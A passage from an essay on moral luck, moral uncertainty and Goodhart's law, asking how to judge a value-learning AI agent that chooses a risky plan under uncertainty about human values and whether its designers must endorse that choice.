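Advice gives objectivists a better argument. In one of Kolodny and MacFarlane's dialogues, a rescuer concludes that she ought to block neither shaft. An adviser who knows where the miners are tells her, "No, you ought to block shaft A." He seems to disagree with her and to be right, although her conclusion was correct on her own evidence. Peter Graham made a similar argument for objectivism in 2010. In his example, which Mason quotes, someone has promised to turn on a light at 6 p.m. and has no evidence that it is 6 p.m. A friend who knows the time tells him that he is obliged to turn on the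 light. Graham holds that the friend is right, and that no plausible theory tying obligation to the agent's own beliefs or evidence can explain why.

Mason replies that Graham has assumed what he set out to prove. She suggests that when an adviser tells people what they ought to do, he is telling them what his own evidence supports. That is why Jill, if a well-informed colleague told her to prescribe one of the risky drugs, would ask to hear the colleague's evidence. On Mason's account, people can take such advice seriously without having reasoned badly before they heard it. *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (Graham 2021) offers only a tentative defence of objectivism.

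A second adviser in Kolodny and MacFarlane's paper complicates both views. He does not know where the miners are, but he knows how the water will flow: blocking the first shaft will cost one life wherever they are, and blocking neither will either save all ten or drown them all. Given what he knows, he is right to advise the rescuers to block the first shaft. But the rescuers' own evidence favours blocking neither, and someone who knew all the facts would also reject his advice, because in each case another action would save everyone. An ex ante verdict on an action is therefore incomplete until it is clear whose information it relies on. For an artificial agent, that could be the agent's own information, its designers' or that of someone who reviews the choice later.

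### Moral luck and agent-regret

Even people who think Jill should prescribe the safe drug may believe that results matter morally in other ways. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the case for this in 1976, in two papers both called *Moral Luck*. Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Any spectator, even someone sitting next to him in the cab, can regret that the child died, but only the driver can regret having killed the child. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. The driver may also want to make amends. People will try to comfort him by saying he was not at fault, but they would think it odd if he got over it too easily.

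Williams also imagined a painter, loosely modelled on Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint on a tropical island. He used the example to argue that some choices can be justified only by later events. In his view, only success could justify the painter's choice, and nobody can foresee whether he will succeed. Not every failure would show that the painter was mistaken. If an injury stopped him from painting, he would never find out whether the project was worthwhile. But if he painted and proved to have no great gift, the project itself would have failed.

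Nagel was more concerned with blame. A driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible, but has nothing to reproach himself for. If he had failed to have his brakes checked and this contributed to the death, he would blame himself for it. An equally negligent driver who met no child on the road would have much less to answer for. Yet people also believe that nobody should be blamed for what is outside their control, and neither driver controlled whether a child was there. Nagel thought we could not comfortably give up either belief.

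Nagel applied the idea to political decisions made under uncertainty. He argued that if the American Revolution had been a bloody failure that led to worse repression, its leaders would still have made a noble attempt, but they would have had to blame themselves for what they had helped bring on their compatriots. He accepted that people can assess such a decision by what its makers could have known at the time, but he denied that this settles how to judge it.

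The outcome-bias experiments are a reason to be cautious about these reactions. If people rate the thinking behind a decision as worse because of an unlucky roulette spin, some of the extra blame for the unlucky driver may come from the same habit. This does not settle the problem of moral luck, because blame need not be a judgment about the quality of someone's thinking. Baron and Hershey note that it generally makes sense to punish people more severely when the consequences are more severe. It is often hard to find out what the person knew, so severe harm serves as some evidence of negligence. Tying punishment to harm may also set a clearer precedent for others, even when everyone knows what the person knew.

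### Different questions about the same choice

Much of the disagreement is easier to handle once it is clear what someone wants to know. People deciding what to do may have reason to gather more information first, but they can only use information they have or can get, so they need an ex ante standard.

Blame depends mostly on the same information, and on whether the person took enough care in forming beliefs. Nagel's negligent drivers are the difficult case, since they were equally careless and differ only in what happened next. Repair depends more on results. Someone who has done harm may owe help or compensation even if nobody could have expected them to act differently, and Williams's driver feels some of this obligation.

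What people should wish had happened depends only on the actual results. Andrić uses this to explain why it sounds right to say that if the miners are in the first shaft, the rescuers ought to block it. He argues that the sentence is true if it means that blocking the first shaft would be the best thing to happen, but false as advice to the rescuers. Judgments of this kind are useful for learning. Mason imagines Jill discovering later that a patient's blood type determines which of the two risky drugs is the cure. Jill can then say that the right thing would have been to prescribe that drug, without contradicting John if he says that she was right to prescribe the safe one. She will also know what to do for the next patient.

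Suppose the agent has carried out plan A and U3 is true. An actual-result consequentialist would say that the agent ought to have chosen plan B, and anyone can wish that it had. Neither response implies that the agent miscalculated, since plan A had the highest expected value given its information. Whether its designers are to blame depends on how carefully they designed the process that gave U3 a weight of 0.1, and on whether they should have let the agent take such a gamble. The drug and miners cases do not settle whether they should have, because in those cases the option with the highest expected value is also the safe one. Plan A is more like blocking a shaft with 95% confidence about where the miners are, and maximin would have favoured plan B, whose worst result is 30. The designers may owe amends even if they were not at fault, although they cannot undo the plan. Comparing the agent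 to the rescuers treats its ignorance of the true values like their ignorance of where the miners are, which not everyone would accept.

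## Whether being wrong about values can be bad luck

The rescuers do not know where the miners are, whereas the agent in the table knows all such facts about the world and is unsure only about values. Moral philosophers disagree about whether ignorance about values excuses people in the way that ignorance of facts does.

### The case against the excuse

In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) describes Anne, who gives her dying husband poison that she has every reason to believe is the cure for his illness. Anne is not to blame for poisoning him, although she might be to blame for not checking the bottle. Harman contrasts her with Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's financial interests are at stake. Harman thinks Max clearly deserves blame.

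Anne is innocent either because she did not know she was giving her husband poison or because she did not know she was doing wrong. The second explanation would also excuse Max, but the first is enough to explain Anne's innocence. Harman concludes that cases like Anne's do not support the idea that false moral beliefs excuse people. In her view, Max's knowledge that he is killing innocent people is enough to make him blameworthy.

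Harman uses this conclusion against Uncertaintism, her name for the view that how people ought to act depends on how confident they are in various moral claims. If Uncertaintism were true, someone certain of a false moral view ought to act on it. People do not deserve blame for doing what they ought to do given their whole state of mind, so Max would be blameless. Harman thinks he is blameworthy, so she rejects Uncertaintism.

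Harman's alternative, Actualism, is that what people ought to do usually depends on their factual beliefs and on what is actually right. Two of her cases contrast factual with moral uncertainty. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise her shooting, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets, so she should not shoot. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to a speaker who says that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong, he thinks there is a 10% chance that the speaker is right. Harman says that Bob should keep his promise. The case is awkward for anyone who weighs moral views by their probability, because a view that Bob thinks is probably false could determine what he should do if the wrong it describes is grave enough.

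Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, defends a similar position, which he calls normative externalism. He holds that the most important standards for judging an action apply to people whatever they believe about those standards, and largely whatever their evidence suggests. In one of his examples, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener, but it might contain arsenic. In another, Martha wants a steak and is fairly sure, after much reading, that eating meat is permissible. Weatherson stipulates that both are right. He argues that Carla would still act very wrongly if she used the sweetener, while Martha does nothing wrong by ordering the steak. He admits that this view is not especially intuitive.

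In *Normative Externalism*, Weatherson (2019) argues that people should live up to the correct principles, and that living up to their own is not important. His main historical example is Robespierre, who followed his own principles throughout the Terror.

Externalists would judge plan A by what it does and by the true values. If U1 or U2 is true, plan A was the right choice. If U3 is true, it was wrong, because the agent knew what would happen to the wild land. This verdict doesn't depend on the agent's weight of 0.1 for U3, and would be the same if the weight were zero. If U3 is true, neither the agent nor designers who approved the plan knowing its effects can defend themselves by saying it was the best choice on the evidence.

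Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, gives a reason for treating factual and moral ignorance differently. There are some facts about the world that no one can know, but moral truths are accessible in principle, so ignorance of them is arguably no excuse. Harman thinks ethics is hard and that people can reflect on it conscientiously and still reach terrible conclusions, but she claims that they deserve blame even then.

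### Expected choiceworthiness

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend the opposite view. They call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its choiceworthiness, which may differ between moral theories. They argue that when choiceworthiness is comparable across theories, people should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the average across theories weighted by the person's credence in each. This is Dewey's rule for value learners, applied to people and moral theories.

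Their argument for it begins with a moral version of the drug case. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The whole vial would save the human at half the welfare of a healthy person, or restore the chimpanzee to full health. Half a vial each would save both at slightly less than half of full welfare. Susan knows all this and is certain that she should add up welfare. But she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

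| Option | Chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing | Chimpanzee's welfare counts fully | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the human | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views. Yet anything else seems reckless, like a doctor guessing between a cure and a poison. An externalist has to say that Susan ought to give the whole vial to one of the patients, although she cannot tell which.

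MacAskill and colleagues then ask why uncertainty about morality should need a separate decision rule. Moral truths could not have been otherwise, but neither could mathematical ones, so that can't be the reason. Someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7. The example also counts against Hedden's point about access, because someone who has to bet now still needs a probability for the digit, even though anyone with a computer can look it up.

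MacAskill and colleagues' other example is Sophie, who is wondering whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it is wrong to eat any animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences make something a person. If the two doubts called for different rules, she might have to spend a lot of effort finding out which one she had before deciding whether to eat the chicken. MacAskill and colleagues find that bizarre. Weatherson would presumably accept it, since he thinks the distinction matters practically and morally.

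A simpler rule would be to follow the most probable theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that its advice depends on how finely one divides the theories. An agent that optimized only its most likely value hypothesis would have the same problem. If its designers discovered that U1 covered three slightly different accounts of human welfare, each with a weight of 0.2, U2 would become the most likely hypothesis at 0.3, although nobody had changed their mind. Averaging avoids this. MacAskill and colleagues are open to replacing the plain average with a rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, provided that it is also the right rule for factual risks. Their argument therefore supports treating uncertainty about values the same way as uncertainty about facts more than it supports choosing plan A.

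Weatherson has shown a problem with a cruder principle, that it is wrong to do anything that might be wrong when a safe option is available. Someone who is sure of this principle, and sure that eating vegetables is safe, cannot coherently be *almost* sure that eating meat is permissible, because the remaining doubt would make it wrong. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this problem by using a separate word, "appropriate", for what a rational and conscientious person would choose given their doubts. Susan can then know that splitting the drug is both appropriate and slightly wrong.

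They also reply to Harman that certainty alone does not excuse anyone from blame, and they agree that Hitler would be to blame even if he was certain that he was right. But Susan weighed all the relevant factual and moral evidence and did the best she could with it. Russell (2020), reviewing Weatherson's book, similarly suggests that people have an excuse if they did their best with the evidence they had and should have had. On his account, Robespierre and the ancient slave owners lack this excuse because they ignored the evidence in front of them.

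Harman answers this by imagining a Max who has thought about morality as much as most people do, listened to the arguments against him, and concluded that other people have fallen for a "wimpy" morality. She still blames him. That seems right about Max but is less persuasive about Susan, who cares about both patients and is unsure only how to compare them. And even if Harman is right about blame, Susan still has to decide what to do with the vial. In *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, Sepielli (2017) argues that a rule based on a person's moral credences specifies their best try at doing what they really have reason to do. Harman considers a claim of that sort true but uninteresting. It is interesting to designers, though, because they have to give an agent some rule before anyone knows which values are correct.

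### Ignorance of a fact about people

Value learning may not depend on settling this argument. If the agent's target is whatever people in fact value, then it is uncertain about people, and what they value is a fact like any other. Alice's robot was uncertain about what Alice wanted, not about whether lava was bad in some ultimate sense. An agent that misjudges what people value may be more like Anne, who was wrong about a bottle, than like Max.

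Harman's own view allows for this. In another of her cases, Betsy can press a red button but does not know what it does. An adviser tells her that pressing it is probably a minor duty, but that there is a 10% chance that it is gravely wrong. Betsy knows that she and the adviser both have sound moral views, so she can treat the adviser's moral doubt as evidence about what the button does. She can infer that there is about a 10% chance that it will do something like kill an innocent person, so she should not press it. In the same way, a value learner can treat signs that people would object to a plan as evidence that the plan would harm them.

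But the excuse works only if what people value is the right thing for the agent to aim at. Another of Harman's characters, Bernard, is a slaveholder in the early 1800s whose community has taught him that he is morally required to beat slaves who disobey. An agent that learned its values from the slaveholders in that community might describe those values perfectly and do terrible things. It would have made no mistake about the people it studied, so ignorance of facts would not excuse it. Its designers would have made a moral mistake in choosing whose values to copy, and Harman and Weatherson would not excuse them for it.

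U3 is ambiguous in this way. It could be the hypothesis that people, on the whole, care a great deal about wild ecosystems for their own sake. If that is true and the evidence for it was thin, the agent was unlucky. Or it could be that ecosystems matter whatever people think of them. Then the agent is in Martha's position, except that the view it thought unlikely turned out to be correct. The designers may not know which hypothesis they meant to give a weight of 0.1, much as Sophie does not know what exactly she doubts about chickens.

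Harman's view also makes what such an agent cares about seem odd. She thinks good people care directly about the things that matter, such as keeping promises and helping those in need, and that wrongdoers deserve blame when they fail to care about them. Weatherson adds that someone who avoided moral risks merely because they were moral risks would have an unattractive motive, which philosophers call moral fetishism. A value learner cares about ecosystems only to the extent that people turn out to value them. MacAskill and colleagues reply, in the human case, that a decent person cares both about doing right and about the particular things that make actions right. But the value learner's designers deliberately left out direct concern for particular things, because they did not trust themselves to list the right ones.

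### When there is no fact to be wrong about

The factual excuse assumes that people have definite values for the agent to discover. Armstrong, whose proposals started the dispute over Goodhart's law, does not fully share this assumption. He has said that what he calls uncertainty might be better described as the known fuzziness of a concept. This fuzziness would remain even if we knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains. An image classifier that sorts cats from dogs draws a boundary that people could not have described, and an AI that sorts acceptable futures from unacceptable ones would also form its own concepts from human examples.

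In reply, a commenter worried that an agent with permanently fuzzy goals would waste enormous resources on things that people might value but really don't. Armstrong thought the loss acceptable if it avoided the likely disaster of maximizing one precise but mistaken goal. The commenter was assuming that people have real values behind the fuzziness, which may be partly true. Armstrong expects that a good measure of human preferences could be slightly fuzzy and our knowledge of it very uncertain.

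Suppose, though, that the weights in the table measured only fuzziness. Plan A's score of 40 would then be a compromise between three ways of making human values precise, not a forecast, and the 0.1 on U3 would not be a probability. The agent would not have gambled, so it could have neither good nor bad luck. It would have known everything about the result in advance, including its score of −500 by one of the three standards.

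Demski's doubts, if correct, also leave ex post evaluation without a U*. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, he asks why anyone should think that a true utility function captures human preferences, and he later remarks in the comments that humans don't exactly have one. He says it is unclear how even to ask how well an agent is doing without a true utility function, although he does not rule out some useful analysis. Plan A still scores 100 under U1 and −500 under U3, but neither number is its realized value.

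Some judgments hold even if no hypothesis is true, because they hold under every hypothesis. Plan B is better than the status quo in this sense, since it beats it under all three. A plan that killed everyone would presumably be worse than the status quo under all three, so calling it a catastrophe would not depend on there being a U*. But an agent that maximizes the mixture would never knowingly choose such a plan, because a plan that scores below plan C under every hypothesis also has a lower weighted average, whatever the weights. The agent might knowingly choose a plan like A, which is disastrous under some hypotheses and good under others. If no hypothesis is true, calling that kind of plan "catastrophic under the true values" has no meaning.

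Values need not be that fuzzy. Suppose people's real values lie somewhere between U1 and U3, and let w be the share that belongs to U3. Plan A is then worth 100 × (1 − w) − 500 × w, or 100 − 600w. The agent's mixture amounts to setting w at 0.1, which gives 40. Now suppose that even complete knowledge of human beings would show only that w is between 0.2 and 0.4. Plan A would be worth somewhere between −20 and −140. The result would have no exact value, but it would be worse than the status quo at every point in the range, and the agent would have been wrong about people. If the range ran from 0.05 to 0.4, plan A could be worth anything from 70 to −140, and there would be no answer to whether it had turned out well or badly.

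There may also be no single U* because people disagree. If a tenth of the population firmly held U3, plan A would be a catastrophe by their values, and the agent would have known this for certain when it chose. These people could fairly complain that the agent had sacrificed what they cared about, and telling them that the loss had been unlikely would not answer their complaint.

Armstrong's proposal to define the desired utility as the output of a specified procedure would bring back both the ex post standard and the possibility of bad luck, because the agent could bet on the output and lose. The output is fixed even though the agent may not have worked it out, like the thousandth digit of π. But the designers have to choose the procedure, including what Armstrong calls its normative assumptions, which determine how observations of people change the value functions. One reasonable-looking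 procedure might produce U1 and another U3. Whether plan A was a catastrophe would then depend on which procedure the designers had picked. If human values really are fuzzy on this point, no further study of people could show that they had picked the wrong one.

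## The argument that designers who hold the prior must endorse the action

Designers who shared all the agent's beliefs about values would have picked plan A themselves, so it is hard to see how they could fault the agent if U3 turned out to be true. Demski presents this argument in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* in order to challenge it. Under the heading "We quantified our uncertainty as best we could!", he imagines a defender of Bayesian methods who says that once people have assigned probabilities to the possible utility functions, they can do no better than maximize expected value. In the *AISC team report*, the AI Safety Camp team agrees that if the agent's beliefs are ideal, its choice is "the best the agent could have selected with its knowledge".

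The argument needs four premises:

1. The agent's weights are the designers' own credences, or degrees of belief, given all their evidence.
2. The designers rank actions by expected utility.
3. The value hypotheses are on comparable scales.
4. The agent considered every option, including asking people and waiting.

If all four are true, the designers and the agent do the same calculation for the same plans and must get the same answer. The designers would therefore have chosen the same action, so according to the argument they cannot fault the agent's choice.

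### Whose weights the agent uses

In the running example, only the weight on U3 matters, because each plan has the same payoff under U1 as under U2. If that weight is w, plan A is worth 100 − 600w and plan B is worth 35 − 5w.

| Weight on U3 | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70 | 34.75 | A |
| 0.10 | 40 | 34.5 | A |
| 0.12 | 28 | 34.4 | B |
| 0.20 | −20 | 34 | B |

The plans tie at a credence in U3 of about 0.109, so designers whose credence was really 0.12 would reject plan A, although they differ from the agent by only two percentage points. An exact match is not required, however, since designers with a credence of 0.05 would also endorse plan A, and by a much wider margin.

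Demski describes two cases in which the argument works. In the first, the true utility function is actually drawn from the agent's distribution, as if someone had chosen human values by drawing a ball from an urn with six balls marked U1, three marked U2 and one marked U3. The distribution must also cover everything that could count as evidence. Maximizing expected value is then objectively the best strategy, and no variant of Goodhart's law applies, because the agent has modelled extreme conditions and adversaries correctly. Demski thinks this case is unrealistic, since any agent is a small part of a world far more complicated than the distributions it can use. In the second case, the distribution records the designers' precise subjective uncertainty. He doubts that a real system would contain anyone's precise beliefs, or that people even have such beliefs.

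That leaves a prior that is "good enough". One way to get one is to spread the probability widely, so that no hypothesis people take seriously gets too little. The numbers give this some support. With equal weights on all three hypotheses, plan A would be worth −100, and the agent would choose plan B. If the designers' credence in U3 was really 0.1, they would lose only 5.5 points of expected value by that choice, and even if they were certain that U3 was false, they would lose 65. They can lose much more by giving U3 too little weight. If their credence was really one third, they would lose about 133 points by choosing plan A.

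A commenter on the AI Safety Camp report similarly recommends priors conservative enough for designers to prove a limit on Goodharting. Demski doubts that a broad prior is enough, because all the value under one hypothesis can be lost, even if that hypothesis has substantial weight, when the value under the others rises enough.

Designers may also be unable to give a single credence in U3. Suppose they can say only that it lies between 0.05 and 0.2. E-admissibility, a popular rule for such cases, permits any option that would be best under some credence in the range, so it permits both plan A and plan B. Designers who follow it could not call plan A irrational, but they would not have to choose it either. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025) adds that people who do not yet know which decisions they will face often should not pick at random among the permitted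 options, and often need a strategy that matches expected utility theory. In a simple betting example in *Choosing from a point of view* (Pettigrew 2025), using the midpoint of the range does better than picking at random. The midpoint here is 0.125, which favours plan B.

### When the prior is itself a proxy

The AI Safety Camp team calls a belief distribution ideal if the agent reached it by correctly updating a well-specified prior and it includes everything the agent knows, explicitly or implicitly. The team admits to being "philosophically confused" about what characterizes such a distribution and whether there is only one. It also doubts that an agent could have one in practice, because priors are hard to specify, computing power is limited, and the actions that look best are usually unlike those for which designers have plenty of data. Plan A is an example. Nobody has ever turned nearly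 all wild land to human use, so the agent has little besides its prior to judge the plan by.

An agent with an imperfect prior maximizes an estimate of what it should be maximizing. If the ideal weight on U3 is 0.12, the correct scores for plans A and B are 28 and 34.4. The agent scores them at 40 and 34.5, so it picks A, the plan it overrates more. The team describes this as a second-level Goodhart's law. The agent used probabilities to avoid optimizing a proxy for the true utility, but it still optimizes a proxy for the correct expected value.

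The team thinks that giving the agent probabilities over priors as well would not help. An agent that thinks the right weight on U3 is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.2 will rank the plans exactly as if the weight were 0.12. If 0.12 captures its knowledge better than 0.1 does, it should have used 0.12 in the first place. If its beliefs about priors are also slightly wrong, the same problem arises one level higher. The team still hopes that Bayesian reasoning on the first level leaves a smaller gap between what the agent optimizes and what it should optimize.

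A small gap can still cause a large loss. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe an agent that can earn a large reward at a final goal. To reach it, the agent must spend a long time in a common state that earns nothing, then pass through an intermediate state where it loses 1 point. After reaching the goal, it has to start again. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and each round trip takes about 1,000 steps, so the agent can earn about 0.1 points per step. Its reward function is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 points instead of −1, because people tend to value progress towards a goal. Under that function, the agent does best by staying in the intermediate state for ever, but it actually loses a point at every step there, which is the worst possible result.

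Van Roy proves that this can happen with any fixed confusion between means and ends, however slight, if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach. The error of 6 points is small compared with the goal's 100 but large compared with the 0.1 the agent could actually earn per step. A small difference between priors can also have a large effect. In the table, moving the weight on U3 from 0.1 to 0.12 makes plan A only 6.4 points worse than plan B. With more extreme plans available, the same shift could matter far more, so designers cannot infer that they would endorse an action just because the agent's weights are close to their own.

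### Designers who dislike risk

Suppose the designers say their credence in U3 is 0.1 but recoil when they see plan A. One interpretation is that their real credence is higher. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On expected utility, part 2*, imagines someone who must either guard a garden against deer or go for a walk. Saving the garden is worth ten walks to her. If she wants her choices to fit expected utility theory and goes for the walk, she is treating the chance of deer as less than 10%, whatever she says. Similarly, designers who maximize expected value and refuse plan A are giving U3 a weight of more than 0.109.

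That does not mean they should change the weight. The forum post *How to not do decision theory backwards* criticizes people who choose probabilities to fit a verdict they already want. Its example is a friend who cannot work out the odds in a complicated game, feels sure he should play, and so gives higher probabilities to the outcomes in which he wins. Designers who raised the weight on U3 only because they disliked plan A would make the same mistake. Their dislike may still reflect something they know but left out of the prior, but they would have to find out what it was.

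Alternatively, they may really have a credence of 0.1 and dislike the risk. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Pettigrew (2023) explains in *On choosing how to choose*, allows for this. The calculation starts with an option's worst payoff and adds each possible improvement multiplied by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and R represents the person's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, this gives ordinary expected value. If R(p) = p², possible improvements count for less, which is a form of caution.

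Plan A's worst payoff is −500, and it has a 0.9 chance of doing 600 points better. With R(p) = p², its value is −500 + 600 × 0.81 = −14, while plan B is worth 30 + 5 × 0.81 = 34.05. Designers with this attitude to risk accept every number in the table and still prefer plan B. They also rank plan A below the status quo. Much milder caution is enough to change the choice. With R(p) = p^1.1, plan B is worth 34.5 and plan A is worth 34.3.

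Carlsmith defends expected utility with a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble will almost certainly save nobody. He imagines that it succeeds if ball 1 is drawn from an urn of 100. Saving Bob, one of the 1,000, on ball 2 instead would be no better or worse, because the two balls are equally likely. Spreading everyone evenly across the balls in this way produces a gamble that saves ten people whichever ball is drawn, which is clearly better than saving one. He also imagines that all 1,000 people are drowning and that the safe option would save one of them at random. Every one of them would prefer the gamble, because it raises their chance of survival from 0.1% to 1%.

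The same rearrangement turns plan A into a certain gain of 40 points. Plan A gains 100 points on 90 balls and loses 500 on ten, which leaves 4,000 points to spread over 100 balls. But Carlsmith moves the same good, one person's survival, from one ball to another. To rearrange plan A's payoffs, designers would have to use gains in human welfare, on balls where U1 or U2 is true, to cancel damage to ecosystems on balls where U3 is true, which already assumes a common scale. His point about what everyone would prefer does not apply either, because wild ecosystems bear the risk of plan A and gain nothing if it goes well. Carlsmith calls examples with lives and urns "easy mode" for expected utility theory.

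Pettigrew and colleagues have a different objection to theories like Buchak's. They ask whether people who do not yet know which decision they will face would want to leave it to someone who shares their decision theory and beliefs. Designers are in a similar position when they build an agent before knowing what plans it will find. In an example from Pettigrew, Verity has a credence of 1/3 that a tennis player will win. She will be offered a bet that pays £10 if the player wins, and she thinks every price from £0 to £10 is equally likely. If Verity maximizes expected value, she would pay up to £3.33 and would be happy to delegate to another expected-value maximizer with the same credence. She would not delegate to one with a credence of 1/2, who might pay £4.

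Now suppose that Verity uses R(p) = p². She would pay only up to £1.11, but she would not delegate to someone with exactly her credence and attitude. Once she sees a price below £1.11, she has a 1/3 chance of winning, which she weights as 1/9. Before she knows the price, she wins only if the price is that low and the player wins. The chance of that is 1/27, which she weights as 1/729. By her own rule, she would do better with a delegate who refused every bet. Pettigrew argues that a theory cannot be correct if, by its own standard, people should not use it.

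This is a good reason for designers to prefer expected utility theory, which always recommends itself, and then to give the agent exactly their own credences. It does not make plan A acceptable to cautious designers. In one set of Pettigrew's calculations, a person with R(p) = p² would prefer to use an exponent between 1.2 and 2, and in another an exponent of 2.1. Designers with any of these attitudes would still choose plan B. Once they have the table, they also know which decision they face. Expected utility theory is not the only theory that can pass the test, since rules based only on worst cases sometimes recommend themselves too.

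### A common scale

Increasing every payoff under U3 by about 10.4% would make the plans tie, and any larger percentage increase would make plan B the better choice. Adding a constant to all of U3's payoffs would not change the choice, because it would change every plan's expected value by the same amount. The designers therefore have to agree with the agent about how large the differences between plans are under U3, relative to those under U1 and U2.

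A mistake about scale has the same effect on the choice as a mistake about probability. Doubling U3's payoffs changes the ranking of plans in the same way as raising its weight from 0.1 to about 0.18 and shrinking the others in proportion. Designers who disagree with plan A may be unable to tell whether the agent got the scale or the probability wrong. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the garden. Someone who stays to guard it could think the chance of deer is 1% and the garden is worth 150 walks, or that the chance is 10% and the garden is worth 15.

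He tells these apart by offering a prize. Someone who would rather win $1 million if the deer come than if they draw a particular ball from an urn of 20 must think the chance of deer is above 5%. This works because everyone will find out whether the deer came. A very thorough study might settle such a bet if U3 is a hypothesis about what people value, but nobody could ever settle it if U3 is a hypothesis about what matters regardless of what people think.

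The designers might instead reject the agent's way of combining the hypotheses. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (2025) finds problems with maximizing expected choiceworthiness, with following a favourite moral theory, and with rules that avoid trade-offs between theories. It proposes relying more on deliberation and on making judgments cohere. Designers who followed this approach might choose plan A, but an expected-value calculation alone would not commit them to it.

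Demski mentions a rule for which units do not matter. The agent raises each hypothesis's utility to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Doubling U3 then multiplies every plan's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. An agent with this rule would never reduce one hypothesis's utility to zero to benefit the others. But designers would have to decide where zero is. If they put it at −500, plan A scores zero and plan B wins, whereas at −10,000 plan A wins narrowly. Demski expects the rule to have problems of its own, but mentions it to show that decision theory does not force an agent to sacrifice a hypothesis completely.

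### Asking, waiting and better plans

An agent that knew which hypothesis was true would choose plan A under U1 or U2 and plan B under U3. Its average result would be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 30 = 93, which is 53 points more than plan A's expected value. An agent that doesn't know should therefore be willing to give up as much as 53 points to find out.

Less reliable information is valuable too. Suppose the agent can ask an adviser who is right 80% of the time about whether U3 is true. It follows plan A if the adviser says no and plan B if the adviser says yes. Plan A contributes 0.72 × 100 − 0.02 × 500 = 62 points to the average and plan B contributes 0.18 × 35 + 0.08 × 30 = 8.7, for a total of 70.7, which is 30.7 points more than without the advice. Because the two plans have similar averages without advice, even an adviser who is right 53% of the time would be worth consulting if the advice were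 free.

If the agent could easily have asked and did not, the designers can fault its choice without disputing any number in the table. Van Roy makes this criticism of the genie who granted King Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold. The genie could have asked, "are you really sure? even food?" before doing much damage.

In the comments under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reader named Maxwell defended Bayesian methods on the grounds that the agent can ask a human overseer questions. He compared the prior to a net that contains the true utility function. The overseer's answers tighten the net until the remaining hypotheses agree on what to do, or until further questions can't easily distinguish them. If a plan scores very badly under even one plausible hypothesis, he argued, asking about that plan is very valuable.

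Demski replied that there must be a limit. The agent should not use a whole galaxy's resources to study ever-finer details of human preferences, or take every human apart atom by atom. In the table, the limit is 53 points, the value of knowing the truth.

Maxwell was less sure what should happen after the questions run out. He was inclined to say a well-calibrated agent that has learned all it can from people should simply maximize expected utility. He also suggested the agent could help its overseer become intelligent enough to judge more complex plans. A more conservative design would forbid any plan with at least a 5% chance of falling below some level of utility. If that level were zero, the rule would forbid plan A, which has a 10% chance of −500, and allow plan B. Maxwell found this rule inelegant because both numbers are arbitrary. Demski liked the direction. He said he was not claiming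 that maximizing expected utility was wrong, only that the case for it was unclear and that people would want it to be clear.

Maxwell also wondered why a highly intelligent system would find mistaken hypotheses so plausible. He compared the agent to someone caring for a pet alien. Before trying an unusual idea, a careful owner would look for a hypothesis that fits everything seen so far but implies that the idea would kill the alien. The agent in the table already has such a hypothesis. Demski worried about hypotheses that the agent already has and that rate a plan as very bad, but that are "out-voted". He expected this to happen most with unfamiliar plans, because hypotheses that rate familiar plans similarly can differ sharply on new ones.

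Another commenter thought that the agent should wait, because people will learn more about their values as they reflect, and this will take almost no time compared with the future of the universe. On that view, an irreversible plan is worth choosing now only if it is urgent. The running example assumes that the agent can't learn anything more in time, but real designers would need evidence for that before they could use the endorsement argument.

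The agent may also have missed a better plan. Suppose someone later proposes plan D, which develops half the wild land and is worth 60 under U1 and U2 and −20 under U3. Its expected value is 54 − 2 = 52. Designers with exactly the agent's weights and attitude to risk would have preferred it to plan A.

### A reasonable choice with a bad result

If all four premises are true, the designers have to agree that plan A was the best choice given the information they shared with the agent. They also have to agree that it was not a Goodhart failure in the sense of predictable disappointment.

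But the designers' endorsement cannot rule out a Goodhart failure on a definition that depends on results. If U3 is true, plan A is still a failure in Armstrong's strong sense and has a large loss on Neth's ideal measure. The designers approved a gamble with a 10% chance of this result, which is a reason for them not to call the choice a mistake, but it does not reduce the loss. Carlsmith believes that such gambles can be worth taking, but he says that having acted reasonably is "little comfort" after a loss and warns against excusing the loss by saying the bet was always a long shot.

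The argument also applies only to people who accept its premises. Someone who had good evidence for a weight of 0.2 on U3, or who was more cautious about risk, could fault the choice of plan A even if every designer endorsed it.

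## Whether the losing value hypothesis would have agreed in advance

If U3 is true, people who share its values have the best reason to complain about plan A. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (December 2019), Armstrong responded to this kind of complaint by arguing that even people who hold the losing hypothesis's values can approve of the agent's policy, as long as they judge it before anyone knows which hypothesis the agent will find more probable.

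### A robot that stays on the left

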